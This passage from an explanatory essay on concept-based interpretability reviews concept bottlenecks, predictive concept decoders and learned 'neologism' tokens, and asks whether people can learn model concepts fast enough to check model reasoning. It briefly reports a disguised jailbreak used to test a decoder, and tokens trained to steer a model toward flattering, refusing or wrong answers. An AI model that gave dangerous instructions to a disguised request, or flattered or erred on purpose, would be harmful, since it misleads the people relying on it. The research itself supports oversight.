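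Some formulas are long only because the vocabulary lacks a name for what the neuron detects. Mu and Andreas recognised one neuron as a detector of vertical rails, which the annotators hadn't marked, so its formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape". Of the 128 neurons they inspected, 28 responded to something recognisable that the listed concepts could express only as a combination of seemingly unrelated things. Another 40 responded to at least some things that really were unrelated, so no single name would have shortened their formulas.

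The way concepts combine can also be hard to put into words. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes new tokens that make a model answer in a certain language or format, and another token that combines these instructions. The language tokens ended up close to the names of their languages, with similarities of 0.44 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The combining token's highest similarity to any word, including "and", was only about 0.1.

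### Finding concepts first and naming them later

If the list lacks a useful concept, the model's own internal states may contain it. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) reported that adding discovered concepts to the named ones improved accuracy on bird photographs and driving scenes. Steerling-8B is a language model that applies the same idea through its unnamed concepts.

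Some automatic methods use only concepts that already have names, so they don't discover new ones. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) follows a common procedure in which a language model proposes concepts for a task and a filter keeps those that are short, distinct and present in the data. A model trained on images and text then labels the examples, which saves annotation work.

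Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, start from a trained image classifier instead. They decompose its internal states into a set of directions and measure how closely each picture's state matches each direction. A filter removes weak matches, and a linear layer predicts the class from the rest. Training uses each picture's correct class, so nobody has to label concepts. To check that a direction stands for something visible, the researchers removed parts of pictures. When they erased the blade of a chainsaw, for example, the match with the "saw blade" direction fell sharply.

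They compared their method with a bottleneck whose concepts came from a language model.

| Pictures | Original classifier | Predefined concepts | Discovered concepts | Discovered concepts used per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 80.9% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 21 of 3,000 |
| Birds | 76.7% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 81 of 200 |
| Places | 53.7% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 51 of 1,825 |

Discovered concepts improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, and both bottlenecks were still two to three points less accurate than the original classifier. So on these tasks, restricting the bottleneck to concepts that already have names explains little of the lost accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the bottleneck with predefined concepts used nearly its whole list for every picture and may have benefited from leakage.

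Discovering concepts shifts the work to labelling them. If a person needs two minutes to check a name, the 3,000 ImageNet concepts take 100 hours, and a dictionary of 16 million entries like the one for GPT-4 takes about 280 working years. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by selecting concepts before anyone names them. It trains an ordinary classifier as a teacher and builds a bottleneck to imitate it, using concepts from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In each round, the method finds the examples on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, looks for parts of the input that only the teacher uses, and adds the concept that best explains the remaining difference.

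Across six sets of images, the bottleneck needed 145 concepts on average, which a person could check in about five hours. Its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. For sorting news articles into topics, 94 concepts worked as well as 31,477, but their automatic labels had an average explanation score of only 0.47. Stammer and colleagues say that verifying the names for their image concepts remains an open task.

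People can also check whether a concept makes sense without using a label. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a study in which 72 participants did three kinds of task: finding the picture that didn't belong to a group, choosing another picture that did, and naming the concept in one or two words. In one example of the first task, the odd picture out was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so two people could give the right answer with different concepts in mind.

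### Predictive concept decoders

Selecting concepts for a task works when the task has a known list of answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to answer open questions about a language model's behaviour. The model studied, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, runs unchanged and loses no performance, but the quality of the explanation can suffer.

An encoder takes in the model's internal states for 16 tokens of text. For each token, it keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, which is a copy of the model with a small set of additional weights, receives only these concepts and learns to predict the next 16 tokens, so the main training signal is ordinary web text. The decoder then trains on questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. It answers in plain language, and an investigator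 can inspect the active concepts behind each answer.

A separate procedure labels each concept using the passages that activate it most. Huang and colleagues calculated explanation scores for 400 concepts and tested whether any single concept could identify particular user attributes. Both measures improved with more training text but began to level off after about 100 million tokens.

The short list of concepts sometimes left out important information. In one test, a disguised request tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to identify what the model was about to do. For the most complicated disguise, the decoder succeeded more than three times as often with the model's full internal state as with the short list. More training narrowed this gap, but a list short enough to read can still omit a concept an investigator needs.

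The labels can also be too narrow. When the model assumed a user was male, two relevant concepts had labels about the names Jeff and Luis. The concepts may stand for something broader, such as men's names, but a reader seeing only the labels could easily miss the connection.

Agreement between an answer and a label is some evidence that both are right. The decoder's answers often gave legal liability as the reason the model refused harmful requests, and a concept with a label about legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. But the label also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active for many harmless requests too. The evidence is better in the case of the model's mistake of calling 9.11 greater than 9.9. Date-related concepts were active in over 90% of such comparisons, and earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

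### New words for people and models

A label made of existing words may be too long to use or may suggest the wrong thing. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose that people and models develop new shared words. Without the word "house", they point out, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and would find it hard to form words such as "houseboat". A new word should be general enough to use often, specific enough to be informative, and close enough to what the learner already understands to be learned. A new word also reminds people that a model's concept may differ from theirs. For instance, a neuron that responds to positive and negative reviews may not track "sentiment" as people understand it.

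*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model can learn such words. The researchers added a token to Gemma 3 4B and trained only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. They used 700 training questions, each three times, with a request for an answer of the new kind. Training favoured responses that showed the intended concept over the model's usual ones.

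They then used the word with 100 new questions and measured how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples. A score of 100% means the word closed the gap completely. They also asked the model what the word meant, and tested the model's descriptions and synonyms by using them in place of the word.

| Intended effect on answers | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
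|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The longer descriptions came from a stronger model, which summarised Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. On average, they worked almost as well as the new words, but single synonyms were much less effective. Some synonyms worked even though their meaning seemed unrelated. For example, asking for a "lack" answer reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Showing that a description changes the model's behaviour therefore doesn't show that people would understand it correctly.

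Combining new words was harder. The researchers trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers that a stronger model would consider more probable. The success rates were 74%, 97% and 67% when they asked for one property at a time, and 39%, 47% and 67% when they asked for all three at once. The properties partly conflict, since short answers have less room for numbers, but the new words still scored higher overall on this combination than examples in the prompt did.

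Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found a similar problem in another model, Mistral 7B. A new word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of the gap by itself, but only 23% when combined with a new word for short answers. An ordinary English instruction closed 86%, so in this case the new word worked less well than existing words.

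A new word can still be more practical than a long definition. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained a token for "recasting", a language-teaching technique, from definitions alone. Putting all the definitions in the prompt induced recasting more strongly than the token did, but the model then often failed to follow other instructions, such as to ask a follow-up question. The token interfered less with the rest of the prompt.

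The learner in these experiments was always a model, so none of them tested whether people could learn a model's concepts. Most of the new words also stood for things English can already describe in a few words. The study in which four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves is closer to the proposal, although it did not name the concepts.

The exercises used to teach models a concept could also test whether people have learned it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a model to name the behaviour in an example, say whether an example contains it, and choose a change that would remove it. A person who could do all three with new examples would probably have learned the concept, not just its definition.

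### Whether naming can keep up

Extending the vocabulary keeps the penalty from growing only if people can name and learn useful concepts about as fast as models acquire them. To illustrate this with the toy model of ranked skills, suppose an unconstrained model starts with 33,732 skills and doubles that number every year, and each skill needs its own name. The size penalty in the table is how many times smaller an unconstrained model could be and still match the constrained model's loss.

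| Growth of the vocabulary | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 20 years | Size penalty after 10 years | Size penalty after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1,024 times | 1 million times |
| 10,000 names a year | 0.13 | 0.20 | 258 times | 151,000 times |
| 50% a year | 0.06 | 0.07 | 18 times | 315 times |
| Doubles yearly, one year behind | 0.013 | 0.006 | 2 times | 2 times |

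The doubling time is an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on its exact value. Adding the same number of names every year delays the penalty but doesn't stop it from growing. A vocabulary that grows by 50% a year still falls behind in the size of model it can match, although the extra loss it causes starts to shrink after about 19 years. If people are always one year behind, the size penalty stays constant.

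Language models can speed up the naming of concepts, as they did for Guide Labs' concept library, but human learning is much harder to speed up. If developers add concepts to the bottleneck as soon as a model finds them useful, accuracy can recover immediately, even if nobody understands the new entries. The concepts would have names, but people couldn't use them to check the model's reasoning. To keep that reasoning checkable, developers would have to wait until people understood each concept before adding it, and accept lower performance in the meantime.

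### What people would have to learn and check

Human memory limits how large a shared vocabulary can become. Someone who learned ten concepts a day would need about nine years to cover the 33,732 in the Guide Labs library, and the model could acquire many more in that time. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) notes that adults can pick up names for new objects without repeated exposure or instruction. But connecting a word with a visible object is easier than learning a distinction that even experts haven't noticed.

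Specialists could divide the work of learning the vocabulary, as they do in medicine and engineering. If 100 specialists each learned a different hundredth of it, a decision that used 20 randomly chosen concepts would require about 18 of them. Most decisions would require fewer, because related concepts usually occur together, but a model that combined distant fields could still produce decisions that no small group understood.

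AI tutors might make learning faster. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a chess program that works out what a player already understands and sets puzzles slightly beyond that. The example is hypothetical, and we know little about how well such teaching would work. According to *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), it is unclear how well AI helps people learn even new slang, which other people already understand.

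Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a cooperative model, may miss important behaviour, and is hard to evaluate because learners differ. A learner may also find an explanation convincing without having learned the concept, so success would be hard to judge from the conversation alone. A better test would be to have learners predict the model's behaviour in new cases without the tutor's help.

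Wrong labels are a more serious problem than missing ones, because they give people false confidence. In *ConceptViz* (2025), a user looking for superhero features found one that seemed relevant, but testing showed that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. Some naming methods make such errors likely. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) names each discovered concept with the best match among 20,000 common English words, so every concept gets a familiar name even if none fits.

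Tests with changed examples can expose many of these errors. If a feature supposedly stands for red cars, an investigator can change the colour and then the object to see which change affects the feature. Stammer and colleagues recommend automated tests followed by human checks, which they say is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. Even when a label is correct, the model may use the concept for a bad reason, because their bottleneck also copies any misleading shortcuts the teacher uses.

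Naming only the concepts a decision needs makes both learning and checking easier. With the method of Schrodi and colleagues, someone who wants to understand one ImageNet prediction has to examine about 21 concepts. But the concepts differ from picture to picture, so a person responsible for all the predictions may still need to know most of the 3,000. The approach is most useful when people review a few important decisions and have time to learn the relevant concepts.

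It helps much less when a decision depends on a large combination. If 3,000 concepts contributed equally to a prediction, the 21 a person had time to examine would explain only 0.7% of it. In a milder case, Stammer and colleagues' bottleneck for skin lesions needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own best accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. They attribute this partly to a weak teacher, so better training might shorten the list. If it doesn't, people could name the whole combination, but this would help only if they could learn to recognise it without working through its parts, as they recognise a face.
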